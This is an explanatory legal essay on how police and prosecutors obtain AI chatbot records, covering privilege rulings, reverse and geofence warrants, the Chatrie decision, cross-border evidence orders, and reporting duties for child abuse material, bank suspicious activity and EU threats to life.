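HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that the FBI seized about 31 documents recording exchanges with Claude when it searched the home of Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a securities-fraud case. Heppner had used Claude to analyse his legal exposure and possible defences, without instructions from his lawyers, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

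Heppner's lawyers invoked attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine. The privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff rejected both arguments because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents. But Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* notes Judge Rakoff's remark that the result might differ in other circumstances. If lawyers direct a client to use Claude, a court might treat Claude like an expert working as the lawyers' agent.

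Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February 2026. The same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, although AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* presents them as opposites. Warner was doing her own legal work and could claim work product protection for it, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. A Texas court has since held that privilege covered a party's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, as Gil (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*.

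Legal privilege would not protect the prompts used to forge an invoice, since even a conversation with a human lawyer loses its privilege if the client is seeking help to commit a fraud. Privilege matters more for what a suspect types after learning of an investigation. A warrant for a whole account may cover both kinds of chat, and the provider is badly placed to separate them. In US cases, prosecutors often leave that to a team that takes no part in the investigation.

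### The Maine warrant

In a *reverse search*, police start from something a suspect typed, received or did, and ask a company which users match it. The first publicly known reverse search involving an AI company started from a question about Sherlock Holmes.

Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify an administrator of at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which contained images of child sexual abuse. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and the answers. He had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and ChatGPT had separately given him a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump, neither of which had anything to do with the forums.

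In September 2025 the investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant described the user by the Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. It demanded names, login details, session histories and IP addresses for that month, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

Investigators turned out not to need the ChatGPT data to identify the suspect. heise online's *Precedent* credits the data in its headline, but explains in the text that he had given himself away in conversations with the agent. He had mentioned medical examinations, seven years in Germany and a father who served in Afghanistan. He also said he was too heavy to join the military and, later, that he was losing weight. Military recruiters told agents the same about one of their applicants, a 36-year-old who had worked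 at a US air base in Germany, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

Gizmodo also reports that the government did not ask OpenAI for identifying information, because officials believed they already knew who the user was. The warrant contradicts this, since names and login details are on its list of requested information. Most likely, the investigators asked for the information and then identified him without it.

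Pfefferkorn considers this warrant narrow enough because it sought a single account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific answers. She contrasts it with a search for everyone who has looked up a street address, which might find an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra details help. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had asked about Holmes meeting Q. A search for that prompt alone would return 800 accounts. If one in a million had also asked for the poem, and the two requests were unrelated, the expected number of innocent users who had made both requests would be 0.0008.

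Searching for a long output can be even narrower, because two people who enter the same prompt usually get different answers. Several hundred words of one answer are almost as distinctive as a serial number.

### Google's experience with location searches

An unusual kind of demand can quickly become routine, as *geofence warrants* did for Google. With these warrants, police draw a boundary on a map and require a company to identify the phones that were inside it at a certain time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021 they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

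After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, investigators used a three-step procedure that Google and the police had developed. Google first gave them anonymous location data for the 19 devices recorded within 150 metres of the building during one hour. The police chose nine of these devices, and Google supplied two hours of location data for them, both inside and outside the 150-metre radius. Finally, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

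The police had wanted the additional data for all 19 devices and narrowed their list only because Google insisted. Google's lawyers therefore did some of the work a judge would normally do. Even the shorter list exposed private trips, including visits to homes, a school and a hospital.

In July 2025 Google moved users' location history from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites Google's experience in urging chatbot companies to prepare for bulk demands. An AI provider could similarly leave chats on users' devices or encrypt them with keys only users hold, but it would then have much less to examine when investigating fraud.

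### What the Supreme Court decided

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion for five of them.

The government had relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Kagan rejected it for location history, because users do not share it in the ordinary sense of wanting Google to see it. She also rejected the argument that obtaining two hours of data was too limited to count as a search.

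The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to determine whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a specific enough description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the second and third steps unconstitutional, because the police chose whose data to examine without going back to a judge.

Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the decision, because US courts generally admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant, even if a judge later finds the warrant defective. The decision matters more for future investigations, because judges will consider it when police apply for warrants and providers can cite it when they object to one.

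### Applying the decision to prompts and outputs

Kagan compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A saved chat is at least as much like a document as location history is. It may also reveal more, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts.

The best argument on the other side is that a chatbot user deliberately sends words to a company and wants its system to process them. Pennsylvania's highest court relied on similar reasoning in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a rape case in which police had asked Google who had searched for the victim's address. The main opinion held that people voluntarily give Google a query when they type it and press Enter. Fortune (2026) reports that police have used the same method to investigate bombings in Texas and a fatal arson in Colorado.

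*Kurtz* was decided before *Chatrie*, and its reasoning now looks weaker. Kagan noted that sending an email through Gmail also requires a deliberate act, and said that people do not lose constitutional protection by doing ordinary things on their phones. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. Courts will probably protect the content of chats, although the Supreme Court has not said so.

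ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) warns that a court order under section 2703(d) may no longer be enough to obtain especially sensitive non-content records. For example, if an AI app regularly logs a phone's location, police will need a warrant to get that log.

Whether a warrant can authorise a search through every user's chats is harder to predict. The Fourth Amendment was a response to *general warrants*, which let officials search wherever they liked. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant because Google had to check 592 million accounts to answer it. By that reasoning, a warrant to search every user's chats for whoever generated a particular invoice would be invalid from the outset.

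Colorado's highest court took the opposite view in *People v. Seymour* (2023), which concerned a fatal house fire. Police had asked Google who had searched for the address in the two weeks before the fire, and received five IP addresses. Google had to search a huge database, but the court accepted this because the warrant's terms made the intrusion much smaller.

I agree more with Colorado for a search that compares a distinctive file with stored outputs and shows the police nothing unless it matches.

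The computer has to check every record to find a particular one, but nobody reads the rest. A search for a common phrase, however, would expose many people the police have no reason to suspect. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers similarly thought courts might accept precise demands for AI chats more readily than broad keyword or geofence warrants.

In September 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) still listed the application of *Chatrie* to keyword searches as uncertain. Utah has passed a law restricting keyword warrants.

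### Does an output identify an account?

OpenAI requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously. Police can easily meet this requirement in the spyware case, because the access key belongs to exactly one account, but meeting it is much harder when they have only an output.

On a strict reading, the police must already know the account's name, number or email address, so OpenAI should have refused the Maine warrant. On a looser reading, a description is enough if only one account fits it. OpenAI's compliance suggests it accepts the looser reading, at least for long and unusual text.

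Under the looser reading, OpenAI may have to run the search to learn whether the demand meets its rule. The demand was valid if the search finds one account, but if it finds 40, Pfefferkorn points out, handing over the list would violate the rule. By then OpenAI has already searched its users' chats.

A two-stage warrant would reduce the problem. The judge would first allow the provider to run a precisely described search and report only the number of matches and their dates and times. To learn anyone's identity, the police would then have to return to the judge and explain why the remaining accounts deserved suspicion. In a geofence search, a county detective in Minnesota similarly obtained a further warrant before Google named anyone. A two-stage warrant would answer Jackson's objection but not the Fifth Circuit's, because the provider would still have to search the whole database.

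In the invoice case, the order should also cover only the account that generated the invoice, so that it doesn't expose an employee who merely pasted it into a chatbot.

### Demands from other countries

Police in one country often need records from a company in another. The traditional route is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. A European request for ChatGPT content held by OpenAI's US company would go to the US Department of Justice, which would ask a US judge for a warrant. In 2013 a US presidential review group estimated that such requests took about ten months on average.

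American law is less strict about non-content data, which a US provider may give to foreign police voluntarily. OpenAI sometimes does so if the demand would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure would be consistent with US law and human rights principles.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, gives foreign governments a faster way to obtain content. A government that has an agreement with the United States can send its orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and was still doing so in 2025.

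These agreements are poorly suited to reverse searches because the CLOUD Act requires each order to name a specific person, account, address, device or other specific identifier. A British officer with an access key could meet that requirement, but one with only a forged letter would have to persuade the provider that the letter's text is itself an identifier.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation introduced European Preservation Orders on 18 August 2026. It also lets an authority in one member state send a *European Production Order* directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and member states can fine it up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

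Prosecutors can themselves order providers to hand over subscriber data, for any offence. An order for content requires a judge and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Germany and France both punish fraud with up to five years, so serious invoice fraud qualifies.

The Regulation does not mention chatbots, but it covers communication services, as well as online services that store or process data for their users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT probably meets that test because it keeps users' conversations and files for them to return to, while a programming interface under a zero data retention contract probably does not. Some services store prompts for a month, only to detect abuse. Users would hardly call that storage a defining component, but providers and prosecutors could reasonably disagree about these services until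 a court decides.

### The invoice case reaches a prosecutor

Suppose the defrauded firm goes to the police on day 45, and the invoice is a PDF with signed metadata. The metadata shows that OpenAI's system made the file and gives the time to the second. The offender lives in another EU country and saved the chat, so OpenAI Ireland still has it.

On day 50 the prosecutor sends OpenAI Ireland an order for the subscriber data of whoever generated the file. The Regulation allows an order to omit the user's name if the order's only purpose is to identify that user. But the Regulation was written mainly with IP addresses and connection times in mind, and OpenAI might argue that it has no duty to search conversations for a match. With the signed metadata, OpenAI can look for accounts that exported a PDF at the recorded second and use the file's hash to choose between them, without searching anyone's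 messages.

If OpenAI complies, the prosecutor has an answer by day 60. The name is false and the payment card was stolen, but the IP address belongs to a mobile phone company. The prosecutor sends a second order on day 63 and learns who the phone's subscriber is by day 73.

Police now have a suspect, but they need the conversation as evidence of what he intended. A judge signs an order for the content on day 80. Because the suspect lives outside the prosecutor's country, the prosecutor must also notify the Irish authorities, who have ten days to object on limited grounds, such as a serious threat to fundamental rights. If they don't object, the conversation arrives around day 90, about six weeks after the firm discovered the fraud, and by then the €400,000 may have passed through several banks.

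This would take much longer if the offender were outside Europe. His account would normally be with OpenAI's US company, and if he had never used the service in the EU, the company could dispute whether the Regulation applied. A mutual legal assistance request sent on day 50 would produce the chat around day 350 if it took the average ten months.

The recording is harder to trace in either case because it has no signed metadata. The prosecutor can identify ElevenLabs from the audio watermark, but not the account or when the recording was generated, and would have to ask ElevenLabs to compare the recording with its stored outputs. ElevenLabs may refuse, or may have deleted the outputs.

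The firm could also sue in Europe and ask a US court to order disclosure for that case. If chats are contents under the Stored Communications Act, a civil subpoena cannot force the provider to hand them over, so the firm would get account details at most. OpenAI (2026) notifies users before answering civil requests, where legally possible and appropriate, so the fraudster might find out about the lawsuit before the firm could identify him.

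## Reporting duties that already bind platforms, banks and cloud hosts

The prosecutor in the invoice case could demand records only because the firm had noticed its loss. For a few kinds of crime, the law requires companies to report what they find without waiting for a demand. Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. In the EU, companies that store users' material must tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

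In most cases, an AI provider that discovers an ordinary fraud or a spying operation has no duty to report it. The existing rules for platforms, banks and cloud hosts give some idea of what such a duty would produce.

| | US child abuse reports | US bank reports | EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect, usually from $5,000 | Information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety |
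| Duty to search | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | Promptly |
| Recipient | NCMEC | FinCEN | Police or judicial authorities of the country concerned |
| Records to keep | Contents of the report, for one year | Report and supporting documents, for five years | No set period |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes, with exceptions for misconduct | Yes, very broad | None in the article |
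| Telling the subject | No express ban, but strict limits on sharing the report's contents | Forbidden | No rule in the article |
| Volume | 21.3 million in 2025 | About 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023 | No central count |

### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report an apparent offence once it has actual knowledge of facts that point to one. The company may also report an offence that seems to be only planned or imminent, but doesn't have to. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

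Those fines come from the REPORT Act of May 2024. The previous maximum for a first failure was $150,000, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The Act also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Online platforms reported 8,480 cases of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the new duty, which suggests that companies had known of many cases, or could easily have found them, and had not reported them.

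Section 2258A uses the same categories of service as the Stored Communications Act, so an AI company could argue that neither law covers it, but the large ones do report. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The 2026 total was about 160 times the number of government requests for user data that it received in the same six months.

Section 2258A expressly does not require companies to monitor users or scan their messages for child sexual abuse material. Because a company only has to report what it knows about, it has some reason not to look. Apple, which did not scan its cloud storage for known abuse images, filed 267 reports in 2023, while Google filed about 1.5 million. Traverse Legal, a US law firm, tells AI companies in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* that the more prompts and outputs they inspect, the more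 they may have to report.

The company also decides what to put in a report. The statute leaves the complete communication and the user's identifying details to "the sole discretion of the provider", although Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* describes them as compulsory. Many companies have used that discretion badly. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence had occurred, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

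Amazon was one of two AI companies with especially poor reporting records. Its AI division filed more than 1.1 million reports in 2025, about 5% of the total, after its software detected possible abuse images in material for training AI models. Police could not act on any of them because they named no suspect or location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon's staff later checked the reports and concluded that 99.6% were false alarms. They confirmed 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports, and its employees now confirm what the software finds on the public web before the company reports it.

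At xAI, which runs the Grok chatbot, the problem was missing information about real users. NCMEC at first considered more than 90% of xAI's reports unusable. It met xAI's staff and then took the complaint to X Corp., an affiliated company. Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate that by 10 January xAI had resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users. The new reports include IP addresses and, where xAI has them, names, email addresses and phone numbers. When a case involves image generation, xAI now sends the prompt too.

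xAI already had the information that made its reports useful, and a rule requiring companies to include what they have would have made xAI include it sooner. Companies also rarely tell NCMEC when an image comes from an AI system. From 2023 to 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Police need that label to know whether they may be looking for a child who is being abused now.

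### What happens to 21 million reports

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people in police forces, technology companies and child protection. Officers said they received more reports than they could handle and had trouble telling which ones mattered. An officer might have two reports that each describe a person who uploaded a single image, and be unable to tell from them which to investigate first, even though only one leads to someone who is abusing a child.

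NCMEC does some of this sorting. In 2025 it passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent, roughly one in every 400. This useful service depends on having a specialist organisation between the companies and the police.

The fines for failing to report probably make reports harder to sort. Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, told reporters that companies report borderline images because they risk a penalty if they wrongly stay silent. Companies face no comparable penalty for sending a useless report. The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) quotes her saying that it "drives law enforcement nuts" to receive pictures of people who are plainly adults.

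Police also used to lose evidence because reports were processed slowly. Companies had to preserve what they reported for only 90 days, and the material was often gone by the time police followed up. The Stanford researchers recommended at least 180 days and preferably a year, and the REPORT Act set the period at one year. The period starts when the company files the report, without any request from police, and the requirement also covers other easily accessible files that give context. For an AI company, that could include the conversation around an image. OpenAI and Amazon both exempt suspected child abuse images from their zero data retention terms, an exception that is hard to avoid if a company has to preserve what it reports.

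A separate section, the U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, protects companies from civil claims and criminal charges over reporting and preserving this material. They lose the protection if, for example, they act with malice or recklessly create a risk of physical injury. Section 2258A does not expressly ban telling a user about a report, but it lets the company give the report's contents only to NCMEC, law enforcement agencies and anyone entitled to them through legal process.

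### Why US law does not order companies to search

Congress could require all companies to scan users' messages so that none could choose not to look for evidence of crime, but courts might then exclude what they find. A judge may treat a company that the law forces to search as an agent of the state, like one directed by the police. The search would then generally need a warrant, and no judge would have issued one for every user's messages.

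The Supreme Court set a fairly low bar for treating a private company's search as a government search in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test certain workers for alcohol and drugs. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made plain that it wanted the tests and reserved a right to the results. It upheld the tests as a reasonable way to keep trains safe.

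A law that made AI companies scan chats for fraud could not easily rely on that last step. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine under a policy developed with police. The Court held that the tests needed a warrant or the patients' consent, because their immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. Scanning chats to refer fraudsters for prosecution would have much the same purpose.

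A duty to *report* has caused less trouble. Federal appeals courts held in *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Cameron* (2012) that AOL and Yahoo had not become government agents by reporting material they found in their own searches. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had gone much further by investigating a group of accounts linked to child exploitation in the Philippines and sharing its findings with the authorities several times. The Ninth Circuit still regarded the searches as private, because Yahoo had its own business reasons for keeping such users off its service.

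Who opens a reported file can also matter legally. Much of the scanning uses hashes to compare each upload with a list of known abuse images, and the company may file a report without anyone looking at the picture. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email. NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and had therefore conducted a government search that went beyond AOL's.

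Courts disagree about whether investigators need a warrant to open a file flagged by a hash match. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images, but no employee looked at Wilson's copies before Google reported them. The Ninth Circuit held that a federal agent needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *United States v. Miller*, reasoning that a hash match is reliable enough that an officer learns almost nothing new by opening the file.

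*Wilson* poses a bigger problem for AI companies than for photo-storage services. A hash match at least means that somebody once looked at an identical image, but when a classifier flags a new conversation as probable fraud, nobody has read it, and even the reasoning in *Miller* is of little help to the police. A company that wants officers to be able to read a reported chat immediately should have its own reviewer read it first.

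Mistakes of this kind do not always free the defendant. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith. But the rulings make NCMEC hesitant to give companies written advice about what to look for, since that might turn the companies into government agents too. Newcomers therefore have to learn from more established companies, which may explain some of the bad reports from AI companies.

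In *Cameron*, the First Circuit found that Yahoo's reports to NCMEC were statements made for use in a prosecution, and that the defendant had a right at trial to question the people who had prepared them. A provider that reports a fraudster should expect its investigators to testify.

### Banks, which do have to search

Banks are an exception because the government can require them to monitor transactions without raising the Fourth Amendment problem that monitoring email would. The Supreme Court applied the third-party doctrine to bank records in 1976, in another case named *United States v. Miller*. *Chatrie* makes it unlikely that the doctrine covers saved chats, so lawmakers cannot simply copy the banks' monitoring duty into a law on chatbots.

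A bank must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) about a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of wrongdoing, including moving criminal proceeds and evading the reporting rules. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* quotes the rule. Because the rule covers "reason to suspect", a bank can break it by missing something it should have noticed. Banks therefore need a compliance programme that can detect suspicious activity, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* explains.

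A bank has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and another 30 if it has not identified a suspect. It must also phone the authorities immediately about an urgent, continuing crime. If the activity continues after the first SAR, the bank can file again 30 days after the end of each 90-day period, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

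Bank employees commit a crime if they tell the customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR), and US rules generally forbid sharing one with staff abroad, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. In return, the law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and over its failure to tell the customer. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to get this protection, though in New York good faith is not required.

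Critics see a loophole here. Experts told BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of SARs with more than 100 other news organisations, that a bank can report a suspicious payment, process it anyway and collect its fee, with little fear of prosecution. The legal protection covers only the report, so a bank that knowingly launders money can still face charges. But a report on file makes it easier for the bank to argue that it did its part, and filing costs much less than turning away a profitable customer.

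### How many bank reports are useful?

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, studied banks that had filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2017. It found that about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The banks want to file fewer reports, so they have an interest in a low figure. The figure also leaves out much of law enforcement's use of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

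The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found that 11.7% of the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigations began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). Based on its estimate of 2,631 investigations in 2025, that is about 300 for the year. But many other agencies also use SARs, and a SAR can be valuable in a case that began some other way.

After decades of compulsory reporting, the US government still can't say what share of bank reports it needs, and nobody has good numbers for the whole system. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised the Justice Department's first annual statistics on the use of these reports, which left out two agencies that track some of their use.

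Raising the threshold would help a little. Doubling it to $10,000 would have removed 21% of banks' SARs in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited in an earlier GAO report. It would not improve the quality of the remaining reports. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes reports that rested on unusual but lawful behaviour and omitted what investigators needed.

The government is moving towards fewer and better reports. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate their compliance work on higher-risk activity. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes that FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Regulators would generally reserve serious penalties for "significant or systemic failures". Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026)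 still described the banking agencies' versions as proposals in late October.

Banks already report some AI-assisted fraud. In November 2024 FinCEN warned them about forged identity documents and other deepfakes, and asked them to include a specific keyword in any suspicious activity report (SAR) about one so that its analysts could find the reports. EU law, which would cover the firm's bank in the invoice case, works similarly. The bank must report to a national financial intelligence unit, whatever the amount involved, and may not warn the customer it suspects.

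The bank and the AI provider see different parts of the crime, and each part can look innocent. The bank sees the €400,000 as a payment to a new account number for an existing supplier, while the provider sees a user drafting an invoice.

### Threats to life under EU law

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the broadest of the three duties in that it does not depend on a particular type of crime. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime has happened or is likely to happen must report it if the crime involves a threat to someone's life or safety. The company must also provide all the relevant information it has. The duty binds hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty of large online platforms.

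The report goes to the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. If the company cannot tell which state that is, it can report to the authorities where it has its EU base or to Europol, the EU's police agency. Another article of the Act prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Article 18 itself sets no retention period and gives the company no special protection if its suspicion proves wrong. Since the reports go to authorities in 27 countries, it is hard to know how many are made or what becomes of them.

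Lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. Saved prompts and uploaded files fit that definition fairly well, but the model's answers fit it less well because the user did not provide them. Still, a threat will usually appear in what the user typed. If a business customer has a zero data retention contract, there may be little or no stored information. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the DSA, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of what it does, but that doesn't settle whether an ordinary private chat counts as hosting.

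The invoice case would fall outside Article 18 under any of these readings, because losing €400,000 does not endanger anybody's life. Espionage usually would too, unless it prepares for violence. If the spyware were tracking an exiled journalist whom a government had tried to kill before, a host that realised this would have to report it because of the danger to the journalist.

### Cloud hosts and their customers

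In the United States, a company that rents out servers has a duty to report child sexual abuse, but no general duty to report customers' other crimes. Hosts mostly deal with misuse through an *abuse desk*, the team that handles outside complaints. Someone might report that a server at a certain IP address is sending fraudulent emails or controlling infected machines. The host checks the complaint, often forwards it to the customer, and suspends the server if the customer does nothing. Forwarding the complaint helps an honest customer whose server has been broken into, but it also warns a customer who is committing the crime.

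EU law requires hosts to give people an easy way to report illegal material, and a host that fails to act on a sufficiently precise report can lose its protection from liability.

Larger operations involve the police. During Operation Endgame in May 2024, police in several countries took down or disrupted more than 100 servers that criminals were using to spread malware. A host can help by copying a server's disk before anyone switches the server off, because the copy may contain lists of victims and the addresses the operators connected from.

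In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI models on its cloud and had sold others the means to generate prohibited images. A US judge let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft later identified several of the people, in different countries, and said it was preparing to refer them to the police. No reporting statute required it to do this. Microsoft had its own customers to protect and could afford a lawsuit, which a small host could not.

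Cloud hosts' abuse desks often know little about who is renting a server. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies and resellers would have to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. A company with a good programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption. The proposal would also have made hosts report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

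Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, but Commerce had issued no final rule by mid-2025, so it was not binding. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the model-training part in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an older order, from January 2021, so the department could still adopt them separately.

Even a final rule might not cover most AI providers, because it would apply to services on which customers run software they choose, such as rented servers. A chatbot account or API key does not let customers do that. Identity checks also have a limited effect on professional spies, who can pay through a front company or steal a verified customer's account.

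### The dots on colour printouts

Makers of colour laser printers faced a similar question decades earlier, when governments worried that people would use the machines to counterfeit money. In response, manufacturers made many models print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. The dots are nearly invisible on white paper but show up under blue light and a magnifying glass.

In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the dot pattern from one line of Xerox printers. The dots formed a grid of 15 columns and eight rows, repeated across the page, that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. An investigator could take the serial number to the manufacturer, whose sales records might lead to the buyer.

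This mark revealed much more than today's AI watermarks do, but a serial number identifies only a machine, which many people in an office may use.

The best-known example shows how easily people overestimate such a mark. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a secret report to the news site The Intercept, which published a scan with the dots still visible. Outside researchers read the date and time of printing from them. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a check of their work computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. The FBI's account to the court did not mention the dots, though many people concluded that they had given her away. Investigators identified her using the agency's log, and a provider's log would serve the same purpose in the invoice case.

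No public US law required the dots, and customers generally did not know about them. A company that marks everything its customers make, and can trace it back to them, owes them at least an explanation. The secrecy didn't last, and in 2018 researchers in Dresden released free software that hides the pattern by adding more dots.

### What would carry over to fraud and espionage

The one-year preservation rule would apply to AI providers almost unchanged. If a provider noticed an account producing forged invoices on day 10 and reported it, automatic preservation would keep the account's business-interface logs until day 375, long after the victim had noticed the loss. Those logs would normally disappear by day 30. The provider would store nothing extra about anyone else. The rule does not help if nobody notices the account, as happened in the invoice case.

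The trigger for reporting is much harder to apply to AI providers. Possessing a sexual image of a real child is a crime in itself, and software can recognise copies of known images, but an invoice becomes evidence of fraud only when somebody knows that the supplier did not send it. Banks deal with this partly through the $5,000 threshold, which an AI provider usually can't use because it doesn't see the payment.

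A rough calculation shows that a duty based on suspicion could produce far more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom one in 10,000 is a fraudster. Its classifier catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It would flag 8,000 fraudsters and about 100,000 honest people, so only about 7% of its reports would be correct. If each report took an officer an hour, reviewing them all would occupy about 60 officers for a year. Judging by Amazon's million false alarms, real results can be worse.

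If the duty to report began only after a human investigation had confirmed the fraud, companies would file far fewer reports. Such a duty would suit espionage better than most fraud, because providers already investigate espionage campaigns in detail and end up with something close to actual knowledge. As with child abuse material, it might tempt companies to investigate less. Lawmakers cannot easily remove that temptation without ordering searches and endangering the evidence, but they could require companies to read and answer credible outside tips.

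They could also specify what a report must contain. Requiring a company to include the account details, times and relevant conversations it already has would not make it search for anything new. The experience with xAI suggests that this would help investigators more than higher fines would.

A single recipient for fraud reports would be valuable, especially if it also received the banks' reports and could match an invoice with a payment. Van Dort proposes a tipline for violent threats, with experts who would decide what to pass to the police, and fraud reports would need similar sorting. The choice of recipient for espionage reports is political. A US agency that learned of spying on a North African government might have its own reasons not to warn that government, and some spies work for friendly states. The consultant in Mali was building surveillance software for his client's own government,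 so the work may not have broken any local law.

Providers would want protection from lawsuits, and they would have a good case for it if the law required them to report. The limited protection in the child abuse statute is a better model than the near-total protection that banks have in some courts. A person can lose their business because of a false report of fraud, and they should be able to sue a company that sent the report recklessly.

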